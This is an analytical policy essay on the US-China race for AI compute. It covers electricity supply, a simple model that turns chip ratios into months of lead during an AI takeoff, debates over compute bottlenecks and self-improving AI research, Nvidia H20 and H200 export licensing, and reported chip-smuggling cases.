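Chips are useless without power, and China has much more room to expand its supply. City Journal reports that it added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in one year. OpenAI's entire computing fleet drew on 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. At the same efficiency, all of China's AI chips would need about 2 gigawatts, and even if they needed three times as much, that would be less than 2 percent of a single year's additions. (Generating capacity overstates usable power, because it rates wind and solar plants at their peak.)

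Cheap and plentiful electricity makes it easier to use inferior chips. Heim estimates that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's 910Cs, with a higher power bill and harder engineering. China can afford the power, but it would still have to obtain the 300,000 chips. In Senate testimony in June 2026, David Feith acknowledged China's "enormous energy resources" but still called compute the likely deciding factor.

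Power could become the tighter limit in the United States. Egan (2025) warns in *Global Compute and National Security* that permitting rules and energy shortages threaten the construction of large data centers. Some of the demand is already moving abroad. A May 2025 agreement with the United Arab Emirates included plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and annual imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips. The AI Futures Project still expects the United States to find enough power through 2028.

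McGuire found that American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centers as their Chinese competitors, and cited a Goldman Sachs projection that the ratio would rise to nine by 2027. Anthropic concludes that Chinese laboratories, apart from their shortage of chips, also lack the revenue and capital to compete.

Money may not be a separate constraint, though. McGuire himself thinks Chinese companies spend so little mainly because they cannot get the chips. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said, "Money has never been the problem for us," according to Egan. The Chinese state is also willing to pay. Egan reports that its main semiconductor fund has close to $100 billion, and City Journal reports that the state-owned Bank of China pledged about $140 billion to finance AI computing centers and related projects. If the controls were lifted, Chinese spending on chips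 would probably rise quickly.

The American lead also depends on an investment boom that may not last. Epoch AI expects worldwide spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. Once the leading developers are using most of the world's compute, quadrupling their supply every year would require total spending to more than double annually. Epoch AI thinks that would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise, American compute would grow more slowly, and China would have a better chance to narrow the gap even with the controls.

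## How a compute gap could become a capability lead during takeoff

Confining a takeoff to one bloc requires a lead in time, so an estimate of how many more chips the United States has is only a starting point. The simple model below converts a ratio of chips into a time lag. It is meant mainly to illustrate which quantities matter most, not to forecast the lag.

### A chip ratio expressed in months

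Suppose that what an AI system can do depends only on effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The leader has R times as much compute as the follower. On both sides compute grows by a factor of c each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of a, but the follower works with algorithms that are d years old. The leader's effective compute is then R × aᵈ times the follower's. The follower's effective compute grows by a factor of c × a each year, so it reaches the leader's present level after this many years:

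lag = (ln R + d × ln a) / ln(c × a)

Recent trends suggest that c is about 5 and a is about 3. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies very rapid AI progress, estimates that compute in the largest training runs grows about 4.5-fold a year and that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year. Estimates of the efficiency figure vary widely.

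With these values, if both sides have the same algorithms, a leader with five times the compute is about 7 months ahead, and one with twice the compute is about 3 months ahead. If the leader has five times the compute and the follower's algorithms are six months old, the lead is nearly 10 months. Each doubling of the compute ratio adds only about 3 months, because both sides are growing so quickly that the follower soon has what the leader has now.

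The same compute advantage would give a longer lead if effective compute grew more slowly. The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years, whereas the formula gives about 10 months at 15-fold annual growth. The essay's range would follow if effective compute grew only 3- to 10-fold a year.

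The AI Futures Project expects a shorter lead. In its scenario, China stays three to six months behind the United States through 2028, and it tries to catch up by stealing algorithms and finished models but never fully does. The leading American project has one and a half to two times as much compute, which by the formula accounts for a lag of only two or three months. With a ratio of 2, the lag would reach six months only if China's algorithms were about seven months old.

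That is a plausible age, but keeping algorithms secret even that long is hard. According to the AI Futures Project, companies learn a good deal about a competitor's methods by talking to its models, reading its papers, and hiring away its researchers and questioning them. It thinks this is why the big companies in both countries are within about a year of each other. Governments could impose much stricter security, but researchers confined to a military base without their phones might quit, and progress would slow.

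### If AI speeds up the algorithms

If AI systems took over much of the research and algorithms improved ten times faster than before, efficiency would rise by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, in one year. The table shows what would then happen to a leader with five times the compute.

| | Algorithms leak at once | Follower's algorithms are six months old |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary progress | Lag of 7 months, 5-fold gap in effective compute | Lag of nearly 10 months, 9-fold gap |
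| Algorithms improve ten times faster | Lag of 7 weeks, 5-fold gap | Lag of 7 months, 1,200-fold gap |

If algorithms leak immediately, faster progress shortens the lead, because the follower needs less time to make up for its missing chips. If they stay secret for six months, faster progress still shortens the lead slightly in months, but the capability gap between the two sides' systems becomes enormous. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that a thousandfold increase in effective compute has recently produced an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. By that estimate, a 9-fold gap in effective compute corresponds to about a third of such an improvement, and a 1,200-fold gap to slightly more than a whole one.

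Secrecy also becomes more valuable relative to chips. At the ordinary pace, the leader would have to keep its algorithms secret for nearly 18 months to gain as much effective compute over the follower as it gets from five times the chips. At the faster pace, it would need less than eight weeks. Keeping algorithms secret can therefore matter more than the chip ratio in a fast takeoff, which supports Aschenbrenner's insistence on better security at American laboratories.

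The example assumes that the follower eventually gets every improvement. If it copied nothing and continued at the ordinary pace, after one year of accelerated research the leader would have nearly 100,000 times as much effective compute. The follower would need more than four years at its own pace to reach that level. The real outcome would probably fall between these two cases. Some leaks, such as a researcher changing jobs, depend on people and would not speed up with the research. But a follower with capable AI of its own could work out the leader's methods from the leader's products faster than people could.

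A tenfold acceleration is not an extreme assumption among people who expect a software intelligence explosion. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden think such an explosion has about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten. Their years include the usual progress from additional chips, so at the growth rates used here, algorithms improving ten times faster would provide about four such years of progress in one, slightly more than the three years to which they give 60 percent.

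### Research runs on chips too

The model has the age of the follower's algorithms as a fixed input. In practice, that age depends partly on who discovers new algorithms first, and discovery takes compute, both for experiments and for running AI researchers. Anthropic bases much of its case on this link between compute and discovery.

Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) helps show how chips become more important as algorithms improve. The paper treats AI research as a large collection of tasks, some of which AI can do. Once AI can do enough of them, a project's research capacity is its number of human researchers plus the number its AI systems are equivalent to. In a hypothetical case, two projects have 1,000 people each, and the follower has enough chips to run the equivalent of 1,000 AI researchers while the leader has enough for 5,000. The leader's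 total capacity is 6,000 and the follower's is 2,000, a ratio of three to one. If better algorithms then let every chip do a hundred times as much research, the totals become 501,000 and 101,000, a ratio of almost five to one. The equal human staffs narrow the leader's relative advantage at first but hardly affect it later.

Compute also affects how useful a leaked algorithm is. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) discusses evidence that recent algorithmic advances have helped large training runs more than small ones, citing estimates of a 2.5-fold gain per year at the largest scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. It illustrates this with an extreme case in which an algorithm is useful only up to the level of compute available to exploit it. A follower with the leader's algorithms but a fifth of its compute would then have a twenty-fifth of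 the leader's effective compute.

This would help the chip strategy, because theft would no longer make up for missing hardware. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation for the pattern. Companies may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were planning ever larger runs. A Chinese laboratory that expected to remain short of chips would have good reason to look for algorithms that work well at smaller scale.

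### How far researchers can stand in for chips

The AI Futures Project argues that even a large number of talented researchers could not make up for a lack of chips. If they could, denying China chips would achieve less. In the group's model, AI expands the pool of research talent 1,000-fold, with every AI researcher as good as the best human ones, while compute stays fixed. Progress speeds up only 25-fold, because the researchers have to wait for chips to test their ideas. The group concludes that even if China had two to four times as much human talent as the United States, the extra talent would make very little difference.

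OpenAI budgets about six times as much for compute as for staff, which suggests that its research depends more on compute. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends efficiently, each input's share of the budget indicates how much more research the company would get by increasing that input. Staff receive one-seventh of the spending, so doubling the staff would yield only about 10 percent more research. However, some of OpenAI's compute serves customers, so staff must account for a larger share of research spending.

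The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so more of one can make up for a shortage of the other; below 1, they are complements, and the scarce one limits output. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate the elasticity between compute and labor in AI research from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries during this period. The more the companies increased compute per employee in response, the more easily one must substitute for the other.

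Two versions of the model gave opposite results. In the version that counted raw compute, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers was 2.58, so the two were strong substitutes. The other version counted near-frontier experiments, whose size is a fixed fraction of the largest training runs. There the elasticity was about zero, which would mean that adding researchers would not help without more experiments. The results differ because compute became cheaper, but the largest training runs grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive.

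Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also had to assume that every company's research compute was always one-third of its training compute. The estimates don't depend on the value of that ratio, but a large change in it over the decade could have distorted both, especially the one for near-frontier experiments.

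Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers how fast AI research could go if compute were fixed and the number of AI researchers grew without limit. The maximum depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers. Estimates of elasticity from other parts of the economy imply a maximum of between 2 and 100 times the present pace. One estimate for American manufacturing, an elasticity of 0.7, implies about 6 times. If AI research were like manufacturing, a software intelligence explosion would end very soon after it began.

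Forethought gives several reasons to think that AI research is different:

- The economic estimates come from cases in which the ratio of workers to capital changed by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion could multiply research labor by thousands or more.
- They measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.
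- Better algorithms make experiments cheaper, so a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can run more of them.
- Not every way of improving AI needs large experiments, and AI researchers would concentrate on the ways that need little compute.

A skeptic can answer that small experiments do not help if only near-frontier ones count. Forethought replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is good evidence against an elasticity of zero but weaker evidence against a milder bottleneck, because leading laboratories were also hiring quickly, and the extra researchers may have compensated for having fewer such experiments.

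In a note it describes as rough, Forethought thinks the maximum pace is most likely above 30 times the present one, and that compute would probably not hold back an explosion until its later stages. It gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that AI could increase effective training compute 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. The AI Futures Project's estimate of a 25-fold speed-up is closer to this view than it first appears, because it implies quite a mild bottleneck. For a thousandfold increase in researchers to produce that speed-up in Forethought's formula, the elasticity has to be about 0.96. With the elasticity for manufacturing, the formula gives a speed-up of less than 5.

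Chip controls work best under the conditions that make a sudden takeoff less likely. If compute is a hard bottleneck, the maximum speed of research is roughly proportional to a project's chips, so a follower with a fifth of the chips cannot make up the difference with cleverer research. But the takeoff would also be slower, which would give China more time to build or buy chips. If compute is a weak bottleneck, the takeoff could be very fast, but a follower short of chips could go through one too.

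### Software, chip design and chip production

AI could improve chips and help build more of them, as well as improve software. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill treat these as three separate feedback loops, and they expect companies to automate software research first and chip production last.

| Loop | What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that progress keeps accelerating through this loop alone |
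|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and ways of using models | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50 percent |
| Chip technology | Chip designs and manufacturing methods | Many months to produce a large stock of the new chips | About 65 percent |
| Chip production | The number of chip plants and chips | Years to build new plants | About 80 percent |

The probabilities apply once AI has fully automated the work in question, and they leave out obstacles such as regulation and war.

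Export controls affect the software loop only by changing how many chips each side has. The number each side has when the loop begins matters most, because a software explosion might be over before either could add many more. Davidson and colleagues think a software explosion would most likely happen first in the United States.

The controls have their strongest effect on chip technology. A Chinese AI system might design an excellent chip, but TSMC would need an American license to make it for a Chinese customer, so China would have to rely on SMIC's older machines. Davidson and colleagues also point out that much of the industry's knowledge passes only from experienced engineers to their apprentices, which makes it hard to train AI on. Most of those engineers work for companies inside the bloc. Davidson and colleagues therefore expect this loop to favor the United States together with Taiwan,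 South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. But AI could also help Chinese engineers get more usable chips from the machines they have, or develop the machines they cannot buy.

Controls on tools would also slow the production loop at first, because even a plant built by robots needs lithography machines. But the advantage could shift to China over time. It has a huge industrial base, and Davidson and colleagues think China and the Gulf states would be more likely to play a large part in an explosion that depends on building things. If robots could eventually make the chipmaking tools as well, the bloc would lose the monopoly the controls depend on.

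Cunningham and colleagues describe another loop, in which better AI brings in more revenue, the revenue pays for more chips, and the chips produce better AI. Export controls interrupt this loop in China because even a commercially successful Chinese company cannot freely spend its earnings on the best chips.

### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

AI has begun to help with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's researchers, surveyed for the company's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026, thought the model made them about four times as productive. In a separate comparison, the model made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for Anthropic's 2025 models. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

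These figures come from companies that sell AI, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The models often outperform people given 8 to 40 hours to solve a well-defined optimization problem, but they frequently fail at complicated debugging.

A speed-up is not the same as a loop that sustains itself. AI could double the pace of research and then leave it there. For progress to keep accelerating with a fixed number of people and chips, each improvement in AI has to increase research output by enough to produce a larger improvement next time, even though new ideas are getting harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues express this as a product of three numbers that has to be greater than 1:

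- The return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They use a value of 1, because both have been roughly tripling every year.
- The effect of better algorithms on capabilities. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and get a value of about 6.5.
- The effect of better capabilities on research effort, for which there is almost no direct evidence.

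The product exceeds 1 if the last number is above about 0.15, meaning that each additional point on the index makes research about 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's best model gained 16 points in the period they examined, which began in February 2025. A fourfold gain in productivity over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, so they conclude that no self-sustaining acceleration is under way. They think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and the gains in METR's survey would imply only 2 to 4 percent per point.

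The conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate of tenfold a year rather than threefold. If that is right and research effort still triples every year, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent that the fourfold gain implies. They also believe that AI's effect on research has been growing, so an average since early 2025 probably understates the effect of the newest models. They do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

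Tadepalli reaches a similarly uncertain result. In that model, a software intelligence explosion requires AI both to take over more research tasks and to do each task with less compute. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks that humans still have to do limit the pace of research. If it only takes over more tasks, the same chips are spread across more work, and each task gets less compute. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for the spread of automation and 1.07 for efficiency. Both must be above 1 for an explosion, which occurs in 49 percent of simulations.

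The model deliberately leaves out the compute that laboratories need for experiments and training, so it does not test the bottlenecks the chip strategy relies on. The result is still relevant because efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Efficiency determines how many AI researchers a project can run on a given stock of chips, so if it improves slowly, a country short of chips will also remain short of AI researchers.

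An acceleration might also be narrow or brief. AI could become very good at research tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making code run faster, while other parts of the work continue at a human pace. If two steps in training each use half of the compute, even an infinite improvement in one only doubles overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts. Once a leader's spurt ended, its advantage would shrink as its methods leaked out.

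Forecasts made before most of this evidence existed were cautious. In August 2025, experts gave a median probability of 20 percent that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8 percent. By May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought there was a 60 percent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. Such a system would not necessarily start an explosion, since each successor might improve on the last by a smaller amount.

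### Anthropic's lead of 12 to 24 months

In May 2026, Anthropic claimed that prompt action might "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months. In its favorable scenario, China cannot match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, and the lead is still growing. This scenario requires Washington to tighten controls on chipmaking tools and to stop chip smuggling, Chinese companies' use of foreign data centers, and the large-scale copying of American models' outputs.

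The claim looks too optimistic at the growth rates used earlier. If new algorithms leaked to China immediately, the United States would need 15 times China's compute for a 12-month lead and 225 times for a 24-month lead. The 11-fold compute advantage that Anthropic cites for tighter controls would give a lead of less than 11 months. At that ratio, a 24-month lead would also require China's algorithms to be almost three years behind American ones.

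But these calculations assume that China's compute grows fivefold a year, which tighter controls are meant to prevent. If Huawei's output were China's only source of new chips in 2026, China's stock would grow about 1.5-fold that year. At that growth rate, and starting from the national ratio of 8 at the end of 2025, China would lag by about 17 months if algorithms leak immediately and 21 months if they take half a year to leak. Even if China pooled its chips and faced an American project with only four times as many, the lag would be 11 to 15 months. Anthropic's range is therefore reasonable if the controls limit China to its own production and that production does not grow much faster. The share of its lead that the United States keeps depends more on how quickly China can add chips than on the present ratio.

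The claim also relies on the formula's assumption that effective compute is the only route to capability, but a laboratory can skip some of the research by training its model on a better model's answers. Anthropic blames this practice, along with smuggled and rented chips, for how small the gap is now, so its estimate assumes that policy can largely stop this training practice.

The most demanding assumption is that the compute advantage will turn into a lasting algorithmic one during the takeoff itself. Suppose algorithms again improve ten times faster while China's compute grows only 1.5-fold a year. If the new algorithms leak at once, the 17-month lead shrinks to about two months. To keep a lead of 12 months, the United States would have to keep each advance secret for about 10 months, and for a lead of 24 months it would need almost 23. (Whether a lead of that kind could become permanent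 is a further question.)

In Anthropic's unfavorable scenario, Chinese laboratories approach parity partly because they keep using American models for their own research and development. An American company that sells access to an AI system that can do research could speed up its competitors' work as well as its own, even if those competitors had too few chips to run such a system themselves.

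## Chips that reach China: licensed sales and smuggling

How long an American lead would last depends heavily on how many chips China can add each year. American chips reach China through licensed sales and smuggling. Washington has loosened the rules on licensed sales twice since 2025, but few chips have arrived as a result, mainly because Beijing has kept them out.

### The H20 and the H200

The Trump administration restricted the H20, the weakened chip that Nvidia had designed for China, in April 2025 and reversed itself that July. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, objected to the reversal. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*, he argued in a letter that the H20 should be compared with the best chip China could make in large numbers, not with the best American chips. He said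 the H20 was well above that level, especially in memory. He proposed a limit that would stay just ahead of Chinese chips as they improved. Such a limit would restrict the quality of each chip but not the number sold, which is a serious weakness if China's main problem is that it can't make enough chips of any kind.

Beijing then blocked the sales by telling companies to stop buying H20s, citing security concerns, after Nvidia had promised Chinese customers about 700,000 of them, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. H20 sales were about $50 million in the quarter that Nvidia reported on in November 2025, according to VectorShift's summary of the earnings call. That was less than 0.1 percent of the company's revenue. China lost less compute than the number of chips suggests, because 700,000 H20s do only about as much arithmetic as 105,000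 H100s.

Allowing sales of the H200 was a much larger concession, because it does nearly seven times as much arithmetic as the H20. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent, and that AMD and Intel could sell similar chips, as Free Malaysia Today's *Trump’s green light for Nvidia chip sales to China* (2025) reported. The government collects its share as an import duty. Nvidia has to bring the chips from Taiwan to the United States for inspection and pay the duty before sending them on to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

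BIS turned the policy into a rule in January 2026, replacing its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the main conditions. Sales to China must not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, and shipments to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the quantity shipped to US customers for domestic use. Chinese buyers must follow compliance procedures, and independent laboratories in the United States must test the chips.

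Because the 50 percent limit is a share of American purchases, China's allowance grows whenever those purchases grow. Even within the limit, sales to China can also reduce American supply, because the H200 uses the same scarce type of high-bandwidth memory as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, as the House Select Committee on China (2026) pointed out in a January 2026 letter. The Gain AI Act would have given American companies first claim on AI chips, but Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and Congress left it out of the 2025 defense bill, according to Eastland.

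### Approvals and deliveries

Companies asked to ship 3.4 million H200s and comparable AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved about 880,000. These figures are from records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November, described in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD received permission for a combined 272,000 chips, and the Pentagon lists all four as having alleged military ties. The review of buyers seems to have been weak. When New York Times reporters visited the address of New Matrix, another approved buyer, they found an empty building, and the property managers had no record of the company, according to Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*.

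By May 2026 Nvidia had not delivered any of the chips approved for sale. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's BIS, told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal," according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

Beijing was again the main obstacle. Officials worried that imports would slow China's chip industry, and one early proposal would have made companies buy a set proportion of domestic chips with every H200, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). By July 2026 officials were reportedly telling companies they could buy limited quantities for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in all, and should favor Chinese chips for inference. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report from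 November, cites two unnamed people who said about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

In the latest reported quarter, which ended on October 25, 2026, licensed sales of data-center chips of the H200's generation were $2.4 billion. ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*, citing Reuters, put the price of an H200 in China at about $27,000. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 chips. Some of the money was probably for other products, and some of the chips may have stayed in Hong Kong, so probably tens of thousands reached the mainland under license.

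The sales figure and the reported stockpile are hard to reconcile. At $27,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth $16 billion, nearly seven times what Nvidia reported. Nvidia may not have counted most of them as sold yet, or the two unnamed people may have been wrong.

In November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping licensed H200 chips to China and gave no reason. By then China had largely refused to accept them, according to Georgetown University researcher Jacob Feldgoise, cited in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

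An H200 does as much arithmetic as an H100, so these quantities can be compared with the roughly 1.9 million H100 equivalents that China had at the end of 2025.

| | Chips | Addition to China's stock |
|---|---|---|
| Companies asked to ship, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million | 179 percent |
| BIS approved | 880,000 | 46 percent |
| Reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | 600,000 | 32 percent |
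| Sold under license, quarter to October 2026 | about 89,000 | 5 percent |

If all the approved chips arrived by the end of 2026, and Huawei's production were China's only other source, China would have about 3.7 million H100 equivalents instead of 2.8 million. The American advantage would be 12 to 1 instead of 16 to 1. By the earlier formula for turning a compute ratio into months, that would shorten the American lead by five to ten weeks, depending on how fast China's compute grew afterward. The chips sold so far would shorten it by about a week at most.

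The chips stockpiled in Hong Kong could matter a good deal in a takeoff. Beijing has kept them out of the mainland because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese products. If Beijing decided that the next year or two of AI progress would be decisive, it would have a strong reason to let them in, and they are already on Chinese territory.

Chinese companies can also buy weaker chips that comply with the export controls. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of one such graphics card, the RTX Pro 5500. Processors not meant for data centers must stay under 4,800 TPP, so three million of these cards could do at most about as much arithmetic as 900,000 H100s. Graphics cards usually lack the fast memory and links that large training runs need, but the order could add as much raw computing power as all the H200s and AMD chips that BIS approved.

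### The argument for selling

Nvidia's Jensen Huang has estimated the Chinese AI market at about $50 billion a year. At $27,000 each, the 880,000 approved chips would bring the sellers almost $24 billion and the government about $6 billion.

The strategic argument for selling American chips in China is that they take business from Huawei. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser when Trump made the H200 decision, had said earlier in 2025 that if Huawei's chips were everywhere in five years, "that means we lost." Huang warns that bans strengthen Chinese competitors, and also argues that sales make Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Chinese developers already prefer Nvidia's software, and a company that moves its work to Huawei's may never switch back. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion article otherwise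 critical of Nvidia, says the strongest argument against a ban is that it gives Huawei a protected home market in which to grow and refine its products.

Chinese officials have restricted chip imports because they think the imports would hurt domestic chipmakers, which suggests that Sacks and Huang are partly right. But a policy of encouraging dependence can't work if China's government refuses to let its companies become dependent. Stewart Baker, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security and the National Security Agency, called the idea "a delusion." He thinks China will build up its own industry as hard as it can whatever Washington sells.

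The argument also assumes that Huawei would lose customers to Nvidia. For now, Huawei seems to be short of production capacity rather than customers, so it could probably sell every chip it made even if Nvidia were allowed to compete. Imported chips would then mostly add to China's compute instead of replacing Chinese chips. Competition from Nvidia might hold Huawei back later, once Huawei's output had caught up with demand. Selling chips to China is therefore easier to defend as a policy for a long commercial contest than as preparation for a takeoff before 2030.

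China's dependence on American chips would be more useful to the United States in a takeoff if Washington planned to cut off sales when one began, because China would be left with a weak chip industry of its own. But the chips already sold would keep working for years, and Chinese officials can foresee a cutoff.

Opponents of the sales also worry about military use. Two senior Democrats, Gregory Meeks and Elizabeth Warren, noted that the Justice Department had recently described such chips as "integral to modern military applications," according to Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China’s military*. Moolenaar disputed the claim that Huawei had nearly caught up, which reportedly influenced the H200 decision. He says in The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips* that Huawei made its gains with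 a chip it obtained illegally from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers through shell companies, and that its next chip would probably be worse because Chinese plants would have to make it. If he is right, Huawei's progress was a reason to enforce the controls better rather than to sell China better chips.

### Estimates of smuggling, and the charges

Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100 equivalents, though very uncertain, is several times larger than the licensed H200 sales so far. American officials believe that at least 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips have been smuggled in, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, which cites Bloomberg. The operators of dozens of data centers under construction in western China could have housed that many. The two estimates are compatible, because the officials were giving a minimum and many newer chips count as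 more than one H100 equivalent.

A study described in The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models that suggest their developers trained them on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. Such patterns can indicate the type of chip but not its location, so the developers could have rented the chips in another country.

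In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people associated with the California server maker Super Micro, including its co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. The servers allegedly went to China after being sold to OBON, a company in Bangkok, and the accused allegedly used dummy machines to mislead compliance staff.

Two rough calculations give similar sizes for the alleged scheme. At the price of an H200 in China, $2.5 billion would buy at most 93,000 chips. Officials say OBON's servers would have needed about 100 megawatts of data-center capacity, and at the end of 2025 OpenAI ran the equivalent of about 92,000 H100s per 100 megawatts. If the charges are true and all the servers reached China, the scheme could have brought in about a seventh of Epoch AI's central estimate.

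In 2025 federal investigators in Texas broke up a suspected smuggling ring that had allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fictitious company, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. Prosecutors have since charged another man with smuggling servers containing $300 million worth of AI chips.

Some officials think Nvidia missed obvious warnings of smuggling, such as Southeast Asian customers buying more chips than the region could use, though no one has accused the company of helping smugglers. Nvidia rejects the criticism. "A startup's growth plan in a friendly nation is an opportunity for America," a spokesperson said.

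The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is larger but less advanced. Megaspeed and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between the company's founding in 2023 and November 2025, making it the biggest buyer in Southeast Asia, according to Head Topics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*, which cites Bloomberg. That sum would buy up to 170,000 H200s at the Chinese price. It is not publicly known how many of the chips, if any, went to China.

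American authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). BIS added Megaspeed and six linked companies, including a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, to the Entity List on November 23, 2026, seventeen months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. The listing reflects a judgment about risk and does not establish that anyone broke the law. Megaspeed says it complies with American export controls, and Alibaba says its subsidiary never diverted restricted chips, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Singapore is still investigating whether Megaspeed made false declarations about its servers.

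McGuire pointed out that BIS left the broad version of the foreign direct product rule out of Megaspeed's listing, so he thinks the listing will hardly affect the company's ability to buy Nvidia chips made in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware disagrees in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, because another version of the rule already covers advanced AI chips worldwide. The omission would then matter mainly for weaker chips.

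Nvidia's Jensen Huang had said for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling to China. Lawmakers who questioned him behind closed doors on December 1, 2026, say he has now conceded that it happens, but their accounts differ on whether he admitted that Nvidia's own chips had been smuggled. Several said he had, according to The Irish Times' *Jensen Huang admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026). Meeks said Huang had acknowledged the diversion of American AI chips without specifically saying they were Nvidia's, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026).

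### What smuggling costs the buyer

In late 2025, Nvidia planned to charge Chinese customers about 1.5 million yuan for a module of eight H200s, which ServerNews reported was only about 15 percent below the unofficial price. By the end of October 2026, unofficial sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000, for a server with eight H200s, according to one of CNA's sources. That was three times the price a year earlier and four times Nvidia's planned price for the module. Servers with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan.

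The comparison is rough, because a server contains more than the module, and the memory shortage may have raised prices everywhere. But such a high price suggests that smugglers can't bring in nearly as many chips as Chinese companies want. If they could, competition among them would push the price back toward the official one.

For a well-funded laboratory, other problems may be worse. It can't openly ask Nvidia to repair smuggled servers or supply spare parts. To build a large training cluster, it has to gather thousands of matching chips and the equipment to connect them from whatever shipments get through. Its supply may also stop without warning when investigators close a route. Small, scattered groups of chips are still useful for inference and modest experiments.

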